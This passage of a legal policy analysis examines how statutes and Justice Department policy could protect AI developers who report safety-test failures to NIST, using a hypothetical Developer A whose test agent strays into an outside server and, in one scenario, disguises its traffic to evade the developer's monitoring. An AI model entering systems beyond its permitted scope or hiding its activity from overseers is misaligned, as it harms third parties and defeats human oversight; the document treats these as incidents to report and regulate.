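The Justice Department can fill part of the largest gap by telling its prosecutors when not to bring charges. In May 2022, it told them to decline CFAA cases against good-faith security researchers. The policy defines them as people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer-crime specialists before they charge anyone under the CFAA.

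The policy probably does not cover Developer A. The company was testing its own model, and the agent entered a server whose security nobody had set out to study. HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay researchers to find flaws, had already urged the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne then wrote a voluntary framework in which companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their AI systems, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The framework does not protect developers from legal action by the government.

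A similar policy for safety testing could tell prosecutors to decline charges when an agent strays during a good-faith test, if the developer had taken reasonable steps to contain it and reported the event promptly. It should also forbid prosecutors to use the developer's report to NIST, or leads from it, against the developer. Otherwise, they could decline the computer-intrusion charge and still use the report to look for other charges. Any exception should require approval from a named senior official, so that hundreds of prosecutors around the country don't each interpret the policy for themselves.

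The department also rewards companies that report their own offenses, but its policies have generally required them to report to the department directly. It could agree to treat a prompt report to NIST as meeting that requirement. This fairly small change would remove a reason for developers to bypass NIST and go straight to prosecutors through their lawyers.

The department can adopt these policies quickly, but it can withdraw them just as quickly. A defendant cannot enforce the 2022 policy in court, and an Attorney General can rewrite it without Congress's approval. The department would also have to reconcile any new policy with Executive Order 14409, which directs it to prioritize AI-enabled intrusion cases. A signed non-prosecution agreement with one company would offer firmer protection, because courts enforce such agreements much like contracts. But prosecutors normally sign one only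 after they know the facts, and Developer A wants to know whether it faces prosecution before it reveals them.

The FTC and each state attorney general could publish similar policies for consumer-protection cases. Each policy would bind, at most, the office that issued it.

### The gaps in Developer A's protection

| Instrument | The 6 safeguard failures | The server entry | How long it lasts | Who can still use the report |
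|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agreement | Protected from disclosure if the research plan includes them | The same | No end date for Developer A's own data, up to 5 years for joint results | Prosecutors, regulators, states, plaintiffs, Congress |
| Exemption 4 and Trade Secrets Act | Logs protected, published rates not | Probably protected | As long as Developer A keeps the information private | The same |
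| Critical infrastructure information | Rarely covered | Covered if the server is part of critical infrastructure and the report goes to Homeland Security | No end date | Prosecutors, Congress, anyone who uses it indirectly or has independent evidence |
| 2015 act | Method arguably covered, bare rate probably not | Technical details covered | Permanent for reports sent before the act expires | CFAA prosecutors, states that allege unlawful conduct, plaintiffs, Congress |
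| New Justice Department policy | Little to add, since a failed safeguard is not a crime | Could rule out federal charges | Until an Attorney General changes it | FTC, export-control officials, states, plaintiffs, Congress |

Developer A can improve its position by splitting the report. It can send the technical details of the server entry to Homeland Security before December 11, and mark them as critical infrastructure information if the server's owner qualifies. It can send the logs of the 20 attempts to NIST under a research agreement with a written assurance of confidentiality. If Developer A also has a worrying biology score, that score belongs in the NIST submission with the logs, because the 2015 act does not cover it.

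If the report were split, Homeland Security would see only the intrusion and NIST only the safeguard failures, unless someone put the two halves together. An analyst would need the whole report to tell whether the same weakness caused both.

The server's owner remains the hardest person to protect against. Unless the server is part of critical infrastructure, none of these instruments stops the owner from demanding Developer A's report in a lawsuit and showing it to a jury.

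## Write the missing protections into a statute

Congress could close most of the gaps in Developer A's protection, because a federal statute, unlike an agreement with NIST, can bind prosecutors, state governments and private plaintiffs. It could borrow wording from existing laws that limit how others may use reports filed by hospitals, banks, railroads and victims of hacking. Courts have had years to interpret some of those laws.

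### The 2022 cyber incident law

The most complete model is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious hacks to CISA. Its protections, listed in the U.S. Code under *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, also cover voluntary reports. They include everything a channel for AI test results would need except an antitrust exemption.

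The reporting duty is still not in force. Congress left the details to CISA, which published a draft rule in April 2024. CISA then missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). It also missed a September target before sending the final rule to the White House for review on October 1. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the review was still pending on November 11. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. Companies would then have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

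Defining which incidents count is part of the difficulty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, points out that CIRCIA still has no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years, and expects the same fight over "critical safety incident" in an AI law. A voluntary channel can avoid some of this, since nobody breaks the law by failing to use it. But Congress would still have to define which reports qualify for protection, and it should do so in the statute so that the protections don't have to wait for an agency to write a rule.

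CIRCIA's wording is worth borrowing, but the law would probably not help Developer A even with a final rule. A large developer could fall within its 16 sectors, which include information technology, but the law concerns incidents that a company suffers. Developer A's agent caused an incident on someone else's server, so the report would more naturally come from the server's owner. It is also politically easier to protect a company that criminals have attacked than one whose own software carried out the attack.

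### The use bar

CIRCIA bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information obtained solely through a company's report to CISA to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. The U.S. Code limits the 2015 act's protection to a company's "lawful activity," so it might not cover the server entry. CIRCIA's protection is stronger because it has no such limit.

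A similar rule for AI would bind the FTC and the state attorneys general. It would probably also stop the Bureau of Industry and Security from basing an export license requirement on the 6 failures, though Congress should name export controls in the statute to avoid a dispute about whether they "regulate" the developer.

An AI statute modeled on CIRCIA could repeat three gaps in its protections. CIRCIA's bar on regulatory use covers only information obtained "solely" through a report to CISA, so a regulator that hears the same facts from a whistleblower may act on them. The bar also does not apply if the regulator has expressly agreed to accept the CISA report in place of one it requires for itself. And officials may use reports to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the incident.

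The use bar harms consumers and competitors. If the report is the only evidence that Developer A's advertising was false, the FTC must find other evidence or drop the case. A competitor that paid for better safeguards might reasonably object. The use bar could also delay action on a finding serious enough that the government ought to stop a release, which is a reason for a narrow emergency exception.

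### The disclosure bar

CIRCIA exempts reports from FOIA and all similar state and local laws. It also treats a report as the company's commercial and proprietary information if the company designates it as such. With these protections, Developer A would no longer have to show that it customarily keeps its failure rates private, or that an account of what an agent did on another company's server is "commercial".

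Since 2009, a new statute can create this type of FOIA exemption only if it cites the relevant paragraph of FOIA, section 552(b)(3). CIRCIA does so. A bill that only called reports "confidential" might not stop a newspaper from obtaining them through FOIA.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, here called the patient safety act, protects reports that hospitals and doctors send to patient safety organizations, which are government-listed expert bodies that study medical errors. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly or recklessly discloses an identifiable report in violation of the act faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each disclosure. This penalty covers reckless officials, whom the Trade Secrets Act's criminal penalty would rarely reach.

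The public loses the most from a disclosure bar. Journalists could not check whether NIST had received a warning and ignored it, and outside researchers could not learn from the failures. Both laws reduce this loss by allowing the release of information that does not identify who made the report, although that works less well in an industry with half a dozen companies. Congress could instead require NIST to publish how many reports it received, what kinds of problems were reported and how long it took to respond.

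### The evidentiary privilege

Congress has kept safety reports out of lawsuits for more than a century. Under a 1910 law, now 49 U.S.C. 20903, nobody may use a railroad's accident report to the government in a suit for damages over the accident it describes. A similar rule, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), covers the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The board reads that rule as covering its conclusions about an accident's cause but not its investigators' factual reports, which plaintiffs use.

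In an AI channel, the railroad rule would protect what Developer A sends to NIST, and the accident board's rule would protect what NIST concludes about it. The second protection is meant to keep a jury from simply adopting the agency's opinion on who was at fault. Both rules apply only to damages suits, so neither would stop a prosecutor from using these documents.

CIRCIA's privilege is broader. Nobody may obtain a report through discovery or use it in any trial, hearing or other proceeding before a court or regulator. The same protection covers a record created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. Under the permitted uses, a prosecutor may apparently read the report and follow its leads, but the privilege bars showing it to a jury.

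CIRCIA's "sole purpose" wording would cause trouble for a developer. Suppose Developer A's engineers write an analysis of why the safeguard failed, both to send to NIST and to fix the model. Because the analysis has two purposes, a plaintiff could probably demand it. A careful lawyer would then ask for two analyses, one for NIST and a much shorter one for the engineers fixing the model.

The privilege deprives plaintiffs of a convenient and persuasive exhibit, but it also stops Developer A from using the report to show the jury that it acted promptly. Developer A would have to prove its care with the original records, such as the log of a successful retest.

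### How courts have read the patient safety act

The patient safety act shows how a statute can separate privileged material from records that a company has to keep for other reasons. It protects analyses and other material that a provider assembles or develops for a patient safety organization and then reports to it. It does not protect medical records, or any information that the provider collects or keeps separately, even if the provider sends the organization a copy.

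Hospitals and injured patients soon disagreed about whether incident reports required by state law were privileged. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, a patient had died of complications after elective spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital. Healthcare Law Insights recounts that a surgical nurse had entered an incident report in the hospital's patient safety reporting system, and that the patient's estate requested it. The Kentucky Supreme Court (2014) ruled for the estate. The lead opinion reasoned that state rules already required the hospital to make such reports, so storing them in a federal reporting system could not make them privileged.

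No majority of the judges agreed on that reasoning, so *Tibbs* did not bind later courts. In *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Hon William G. Clouse Jr* (2016), the Kentucky Supreme Court rejected a trial judge's test that allowed the privilege only for documents a hospital created solely for patient safety reporting. Horty Springer's *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016) describes the decision as rolling back the narrow reading in *Tibbs*. Under the ruling, a hospital could keep its material in the protected system if it also met its state reporting duties. If it did not, a judge could examine the material privately and release what a state-required report would normally contain. The Kentucky Court of Appeals (2017) counted three opinions on these "thorny questions" from the state's highest court in three years.

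Florida's courts were stricter. In 2004, the state's voters added a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents" to the state constitution. A Jacksonville hospital argued that the federal act overrode this right for records in its patient safety system. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed in January 2017. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), a hospital cannot shield a document by choosing where to put it.

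Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether a state could override Congress's definition of protected material in this way. The hospital's objection has some force, since a state could in theory require hospitals to keep almost every kind of safety record, leaving the federal privilege very little to protect. The court declined to hear the case on October 2, 2017, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*, and left the Florida ruling in place.

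Kentucky's latest decision, *Baptist Healthcare Systems v. Kitchen*, gives the clearest guidance. A plaintiff who sued over a fall in a hospital asked for all incident reports. The hospital had an incident report and a root cause analysis, a later study of why the fall happened and how to prevent another. According to the Kentucky Supreme Court (2026), the trial judge had ordered the hospital to hand over the whole incident report and the parts of the analysis that a state-required report would normally contain.

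The Supreme Court ruled differently on the two documents. Jackson Kelly's *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision* explains that the root cause analysis was privileged partly because the hospital had prepared it for a patient safety organization and sent it to one. The incident report was not privileged, because the hospital had made it at the time of the fall to comply with state rules. The court also refused to exempt the facts in the analysis from the privilege. Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports* notes that the whole analysis stays privileged even if the patient cannot find those facts in the medical record.

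The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Federal law protected accident data that local governments collected to apply for road safety money. A widower whose wife had died at a dangerous intersection wanted the county's records. The court held that the privilege covered data the county had collected for its application, but not reports that police officers had written for law enforcement and the sheriff still held. It also confirmed that Congress could make state courts obey the privilege, which matters for an AI statute because the server's owner could sue in a state court.

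Congress should therefore protect the report and leave the underlying facts available to plaintiffs. A plaintiff could get Developer A's log of the 20 attempts, which is equivalent to a medical record because engineers made it in the ordinary course of testing. But the plaintiff could not get the account that Developer A writes for NIST to explain why the safeguards failed, which is more like a root cause analysis.

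*Kitchen* also shows how this line can leave an injured person without usable evidence. If the original log disappears, the facts may survive only in the privileged report. A statute should require the developer to keep its original records, as CISA's draft rule under CIRCIA would for two years. If those records are gone, it should also let a judge release the facts they contained from the report. Without that provision, a developer would have a reason to delete its logs as soon as it had filed the report.

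Under the reasoning in Florida's ruling, a court could also decide that an account of the server entry was never privileged, because state laws already require frontier developers to report some safety incidents. Congress has to state expressly whether its privilege covers a document that also satisfies a state reporting duty, since judges disagreed when the patient safety act left them to infer the answer.

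### Preservation of existing privilege

Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives information to a banking agency during supervision does not waive any privilege it could claim against anyone else. The agency may read and use a memo covered by attorney-client privilege, for example, but a shareholder who sues the bank still cannot get it. CIRCIA has a shorter provision with much the same effect. Under the patient safety act, a document also remains privileged in the hands of the next person who lawfully receives it.

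A similar provision for AI would give Developer A the "selective waiver" that most federal appeals courts refuse. Developer A could then attach its lawyer's memo about the server entry without having to give the memo to the server's owner.

The banking provision needs two changes before Congress reuses it. It covers a "supervisory or regulatory process", but NIST does not supervise anyone. It also lists the agencies it covers. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 without adding it to the list, and banks worried about sending the new bureau privileged documents until Congress added it in 2012. CAISI has had three names in three years, so an AI statute should cover the receiving body and any successor.

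Protecting privileged material that a developer shares with NIST would disadvantage the developer's opponents in court, who would have to argue against a company whose lawyers had already explained its side to the government in private. It could also hurt developers. Once sharing a memo becomes safe, officials may start to expect it, and a company that declines could look as if it had something to hide. The statute should forbid NIST from requiring privileged material or penalizing a company for withholding it.

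### The liability shield

Banks must send the government suspicious activity reports about customers who may be laundering money or committing other crimes. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3), neither the bank nor its employees are "liable to any person" for the disclosure. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith to be protected. CIRCIA's protection is narrower and clearer. It requires courts to dismiss lawsuits based solely on the submission of a report.

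Developer A needs this shield less than a bank does, because a bank reports its customers, while Developer A mainly reports itself. But the shield would still defeat any lawsuit by the server's owner over confidential files in the agent's log, and any claim by a cloud provider that the report broke a nondisclosure agreement.

People whose information wrongly ends up in a report would lose a remedy. Requiring good faith and the removal of unnecessary personal data would limit the harm. Congress should not copy the rule that forbids banks from telling a customer about a suspicious activity report. A money launderer might flee if warned, but the server's owner needs a warning so they can change its passwords.

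The patient safety act also protects people inside the reporting organization. A hospital may not fire, demote or refuse to promote an employee for reporting in good faith, and an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for reinstatement. An AI statute without such a rule would protect Developer A, but its engineers might stay silent for fear of retaliation.

### The antitrust exemption

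A developer does not violate antitrust law by sending a report to the government, but the risk begins when competitors discuss what the report means for all of them. If Developer A's safeguard has a weakness that other models share, engineers at several companies should discuss it. If the companies then agree to delay their next releases until they have fixed it, they are restricting supply together, and customers might sue.

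The 2015 act lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators without violating antitrust law, but it does not let them fix prices, divide markets or share plans for future competition. The Defense Production Act sets stricter conditions on voluntary agreements between companies. It gives the companies an antitrust defense only if the government has approved the agreement, and it requires federal officials to oversee the meetings.

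An antitrust exemption limited to technical findings would carry little risk. An exemption that covered joint delays would be riskier, because the largest developers could use a safety concern to protect their own products from a smaller rival's release. Congress could allow exchanges of findings in general but require the Justice Department to approve any agreement on timing. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, so the antitrust exemption is probably the least urgent of the missing protections.

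### Reporting is different from causing harm

The protections above cover the consequences of telling the government something, but they do not excuse Developer A from paying for damage its model causes. The laws they come from draw the same distinction. A hospital that files a root cause analysis can still lose a malpractice case, a railroad can still owe money to injured passengers, and a bank that reports one customer can still face charges for laundering another's money. CIRCIA's shield expressly excludes any lawsuit that concerns more than the submission.

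Some people would go further and give developers immunity for harm if they take part. They point out that the narrow protections don't reduce the developer's largest financial risk. If an attacker uses Developer A's model to cause $5 million in damage, the victim can still demand the original log of the 20 attempts, so a lawyer who looks at the company's total exposure may still advise it to test less and write less down. A promise of immunity would change that advice. The public would give up lawsuits that might have failed anyway, and in return would learn about dangerous weaknesses across the industry before anyone exploited them.

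Such bargains have precedents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, and in 1986 Congress restricted lawsuits against makers of childhood vaccines. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would give AI developers who publish technical documentation immunity from some claims over professionals' use of their products.

The main objection is that the victim, here the server's owner, never agreed to the bargain. The owner receives none of the channel's benefits and would lose a claim because the company that caused the damage had filed a report with NIST.

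Immunity would also weaken the developer's reason to take care. In the earlier negligence example, a better safeguard cost $200,000, and the expected loss without it was $260,000 at the top of the confidence interval. A developer that expects to pay for the loss would buy the safeguard. With full immunity, it would save $200,000 by not buying it and leave other people with an expected loss of $260,000. A low enough cap on damages has the same effect. The example implies a 5.2% chance of a successful attack, so a $1 million cap would reduce the developer's expected payment to $52,000, which is less than the price of the safeguard. The cap would have to exceed about $3.8 million for the safeguard to be worth buying. Reputation and regulation also give developers reasons to take care, so real companies would take somewhat more care than this example suggests.

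One reply from supporters is that victims could be compensated from a fund instead of through lawsuits. The vaccine law finances such a fund with a tax on each dose, and people with certain listed injuries do not have to prove fault. A fund would address the complaint about victims better than the complaint about care, unless companies with worse safety records paid more into it. It would also be hard to set up for AI, because nobody has a list of typical injuries or a good estimate of how often they will occur.

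Lawsuits are also a poor deterrent for the worst harms, because a company cannot pay damages larger than its assets. The threat of a $500 billion judgment therefore adds little to the threat of a $50 billion one. But this is a reason for compulsory insurance or direct regulation at least as much as for immunity, and it doesn't apply to a $5 million loss that Developer A could easily pay.

A more promising compromise would let the jury consider a developer's participation without making it decisive. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation opposed blanket safe harbors and called for developers to remain accountable for severe harms. Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard, because it leaves open whether following the federal rules would be a safe harbor or only evidence of due care. Under a safe harbor, a judge would dismiss the server owner's claim once Developer A proved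 that it had followed the rules. If compliance were only evidence of due care, the owner could reply that Developer A found the problem on Monday and ran the same test on Tuesday.

Evidence of due care is the better rule, because it rewards a developer for fixing the problem rather than for filing the report. Wider immunity should at least wait for evidence that narrower protections fail to bring in reports, because taking immunity away from an industry would be much harder than adding it later.

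### A draft clause

Congress could put the protections into words like these:

1. A developer makes a protected report when it sends a test result to the receiving body in good faith. Drafts, and any analysis written mainly for the report, have the same protection.
2. No federal, state or local authority may use a protected report to penalize the developer, regulate it or restrict its products.
3. A protected report is exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5 and any similar state or local law.
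4. Nobody may obtain a protected report in a lawsuit or offer it as evidence.
5. Sending a document to the receiving body does not waive any legal privilege against anyone else.
6. Nobody may sue a developer or its employees for making a protected report, and a developer may not punish an employee for contributing to one.
7. Developers may discuss the technical findings in protected reports at meetings that the receiving body runs and records. They may not discuss prices or customers, or agree on release dates without the Justice Department's approval.
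8. This clause does not protect original records, facts or conduct, and it does not limit liability for harm. The developer must keep its original records for five years. If they are missing, a court may release the same facts from the report.

Item 1 uses "mainly" where CIRCIA has "solely", so that Developer A can send NIST the same analysis it gives its engineers. Lawyers would argue about what "mainly" means, but the duty to keep original records makes that argument less important.

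| Person | The 6 safeguard failures | The server entry |
|---|---|---|
| FTC lawyer | Cannot cite the report, but can demand the test log and compare it with Developer A's advertising | Cannot cite the report, but can demand the agent's log |
| Export-control official | Cannot restrict the model because of the report, but can act on the government's own tests | The same |
| Federal prosecutor | Has no crime to charge | Cannot use the report as evidence, but can charge a crime with other evidence |
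| Newspaper | Cannot get the report | Cannot get the report |
| Injured plaintiff | Can get the test log and sue over an attack that the model helped with | The owner can get the agent's log and sue over the entry |
| Rival developer | Can hear the technical findings at an official meeting | The same, without the owner's confidential files |

The clause works well for the safeguard failures. Developer A can explain candidly why 6 of its 20 attempts succeeded, and a later plaintiff is no worse off than if the company had told NIST nothing.

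The server entry is harder. The clause does not specify whether a prosecutor may use the report as a lead to other evidence, so Congress would have to settle that when it writes the exceptions. The server's owner also cannot demand a log that it does not know exists. Congress could solve this by protecting the report on the entry only if Developer A promptly tells the owner what happened.

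## Set the exceptions and fit the channel to mandatory reporting laws

The draft clause protects any test result that a developer sends in good faith, whatever it reveals. A developer whose engineers had deliberately sent an agent into a rival's server could report the intrusion candidly and then try to keep the report out of evidence at its trial. Congress would have to limit this protection and make it work alongside state and European laws that require developers to report some of the same events to officials who can fine them.

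### What the protection should not cover

| Exception | Trigger | Who decides | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate crime | An employee intended the offense or knew the agent would commit it | A federal judge, after reading the report in private | Prosecutors may use the report and follow its leads |
| False report | The developer knowingly misstated something important | NIST refers the matter, and a court decides | Prosecutors may use the report to prove the falsehood |
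| Concealment | The developer knowingly left out an important part of a test it reported, or destroyed the records | The same | The report on that test loses its protection |
| Imminent danger to life | A specific threat of death or serious injury that a warning could reduce | A named NIST official, within hours | A warning to anyone who can act on it, but no penalty |
| Independent facts | An authority got the fact from another source | The judge in the case, with the authority bearing the burden of proof | Ordinary use of the fact |

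The exception for crime should cover only deliberate crime. The channel exists to collect reports of accidents and unintended weaknesses, so it loses little by not protecting a confession to a planned break-in. But an exception for any possible "crime", like NASA's, would send Developer A's server entry to the Justice Department before anyone had asked what its engineers intended. The word "deliberate" keeps the entry protected if they honestly believed the test environment was sealed.

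A harder case is a team that sees an agent escape on Monday and runs the same test on Tuesday. The team may be reckless without knowing that the agent will escape again. For a first report, Congress should probably deny protection only if the developer knew the agent would escape, because a developer that expects to argue over whether it was reckless will not file. A developer that reports an escape and then repeats the test without fixing anything has a weaker claim to protection.

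A judge should decide when this exception applies, because prosecutors could find the crimes in NIST's files only by reading every file. Under the patient safety act, protected material can likewise enter a criminal case only after a judge has examined it privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. For AI reports, either NIST's lawyers or a prosecutor with other evidence of intent could ask for the ruling.

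Without an exception for false reports, the draft clause would make lying to NIST nearly impossible to prosecute, because the privilege would keep the report itself from the jury. The exception should not cover honest mistakes, and a developer should have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct its figures.

A report can conceal results even if every sentence in it is true. For example, it would be misleading if Developer A reported "6 of 20" without mentioning 20 discarded attempts. The statute should therefore require a developer to state how many attempts it made and how many it excluded for each test it reports. It should not penalize the developer for staying silent about other tests, since that would make a voluntary channel compulsory.

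Officials should not have to wait for a judge before warning of a danger to life. If the server that Developer A's agent entered belonged to a hospital, and the agent had changed infusion pump settings, a NIST official should call the hospital that day. The exception should allow only the warning. The hospital's regulator could learn of the danger and act to protect patients, but it could not fine Developer A based on the call.

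Some officials will want a broader exception that lets the government stop the release of a dangerous model. The Fable 5 directive is a reason for caution, because almost any safeguard failure can be described as a national security risk. A fair compromise might be a short hold, for example 14 days, that a senior official must sign and that lapses unless the government produces evidence from its own tests. Policymakers would also have to decide whether the government may use Developer A's report to choose which test to run.

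### Derivative use, step by step

A prosecutor can build a case on a protected report without ever showing it to a jury:

1. Developer A tells NIST that its agent entered a server, and gives the server's address.
2. A NIST employee passes the address to an FBI agent.
3. The FBI agent calls the server's owner, who had noticed nothing and now finds records of the login.
4. The records point to Developer A, and a grand jury subpoenas the agent's log.
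5. At trial, the prosecutor shows the jury the login records and the log, and does not mention the report.

The login records and the log are new evidence, but the prosecutor found both because of the report. The bar's scope determines whether the jury may see evidence found this way.

The usual reference point is *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give self-incriminating testimony, but the government can compel the testimony if it grants immunity. The Supreme Court held in *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892) that banning use of the testimony itself was not enough, because prosecutors could still use it to search for other evidence. In *Kastigar*, the Court held that banning both direct and derivative use was enough. The government could still prosecute the witness, but had to prove its evidence came from a source wholly independent of the testimony.

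Congress can offer Developer A either bar. *Kastigar* does not control the choice, because Developer A's report is voluntary and a corporation has no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination.

| Evidence against Developer A | Bar on direct use only | Bar that also covers derivative use |
|---|---|---|
| The report to NIST | Excluded | Excluded |
| Login records that the owner found after the FBI's call | Allowed | Excluded |
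| The agent's log, subpoenaed because of those records | Allowed | Excluded |
| Login records that the owner found after a warning from Developer A | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A complaint the owner made before the report | Allowed | Allowed, if the prosecutor can prove the date |
| The government's own repeat of the 20 attempts, prompted by the report | Allowed | Excluded |

A bar on direct use alone does little to reassure Developer A, since an investigator can learn from the report exactly where to look. The wider bar would make it much safer for Developer A to be candid, but it can also block cases that should go ahead.

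One reason is that it is hard to prove where an idea came from. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on television in 1987 under a grant of immunity. Prosecutors had sealed much of their evidence beforehand to show they had gathered it independently. They won convictions, but a federal appeals court set them aside in 1990 because witnesses might have drawn on his testimony. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year. An AI case could fail the same way if an important witness had read Developer A's report, even if the prosecutor had not.

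The wider bar could also encourage developers to overload their reports. A developer that expected an investigation could name every server, file and employee connected with the matter, then claim that whatever investigators found later came from the report. A badly drafted bar could protect outsiders too, such as a criminal who had exploited the weakness in Developer A's safeguards. Prosecutors should be free to use the report against that criminal, so the bar should cover only the developer that reported and its employees.

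These problems shrink if investigators and their witnesses never see the reports. The information barrier would help prosecutors as well as developers, because an office that never had access to a report can easily show that it did not use it.

Congress could combine the two bars. Regulators, including the FTC and export-control officials, would have no access to reports and could not use leads from them. Prosecutors could follow leads only after a judge had found evidence of deliberate crime. An accidental server entry could still lead to charges, but the case would have to start from another source, most likely the server's owner. Congress could make sure the owner learns of the entry by protecting the report on it only if Developer A promptly tells the owner.

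### Reporting duties that already exist

Developers must also send some reports to bodies that offer no such promise. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. In Europe, the AI Act binds developers of the largest models sold there, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026).

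| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | The same as New York | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
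| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same | No separate deadline in Kodama and Chen's summary |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law, but officials may share reports with other agencies | The same | The same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the office overseeing compliance | Attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
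| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the state penalties in the table apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's figures come from the State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act and rules out private lawsuits over violations.

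None of the three state laws bars the use of reports in enforcement. California's comes closest to NASA's arrangement because the state's emergency office cannot fine anyone. But that office may pass a report to other state agencies after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets and security, and the law does not stop the attorney general from using the report. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would enforce SB 53, is already suing OpenAI over its agents' behavior.

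New York keeps reporting less separate from enforcement. The office that receives reports also oversees enforcement, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires it to consider sending reports to the attorney general. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* removes the separation completely by making the attorney general a direct recipient of reports.

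A developer can keep its state reports brief, because all three states ask for little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Under the European code, signatories must provide much more, including updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The required contents include a timeline, the people affected, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices.

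Congress would most want to protect the root cause analysis, but under the code the developer sends it to the AI Office, which can fine the developer. A US privilege would not bind the AI Office. The draft clause also covers only an analysis written mainly for the US report, so an American plaintiff could probably demand one that Developer A wrote mainly for the AI Office. To prevent this, Developer A should write the American analysis first and adapt it for Europe, or Congress should extend the privilege to analyses that foreign law requires.

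### Which of Developer A's findings trigger a duty

Most test results do not trigger an incident report. California and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical terms, as any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
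- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The 6 safeguard failures fit none of these. The server entry hurt nobody and did not cost $1 billion, so only the last item, on deception, could apply. That item excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion arguably does not apply here, because Developer A was testing whether the model would carry out a cyberattack, not whether it would deceive its own developer. California probably requires an incident report if the agent disguised its network traffic to get past Developer A's monitoring and this materially increased catastrophic risk, but probably not if the agent only used an open connection.

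Findings that are not incidents can still reach officials or the public. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Those assessments include the risk that a model gets around oversight, so the server entry might appear in the summaries. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, with the results, by the day it deploys a new model. The 6 failures may belong in that document. Giving NIST the model for testing would not make that deadline earlier, because SB 53 does not count access for evaluation as deployment.

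A voluntary promise can also become a legal duty. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's policy included a pledge to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information about serious unmitigated risks. The institute found no comparable pledge from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. If Developer A's framework promised to report every safeguard failure to NIST within ten days, California could penalize the developer for reporting late. Congress should make clear that a report still counts as "voluntary" under the channel even if a developer's framework promises it.

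### One finding, several recipients

Suppose Developer A discovers the server entry at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, with a release planned for February 8. The log shows that the agent disguised its traffic, and the company's lawyers conclude the same morning that this is a critical safety incident.

- New York, Illinois's emergency agency and Illinois's attorney general must hear by 9 a.m. on Thursday, January 14.
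- If the entry counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, the AI Office must hear by January 16.
- California must hear by January 26.
- The public summaries are due by February 8.

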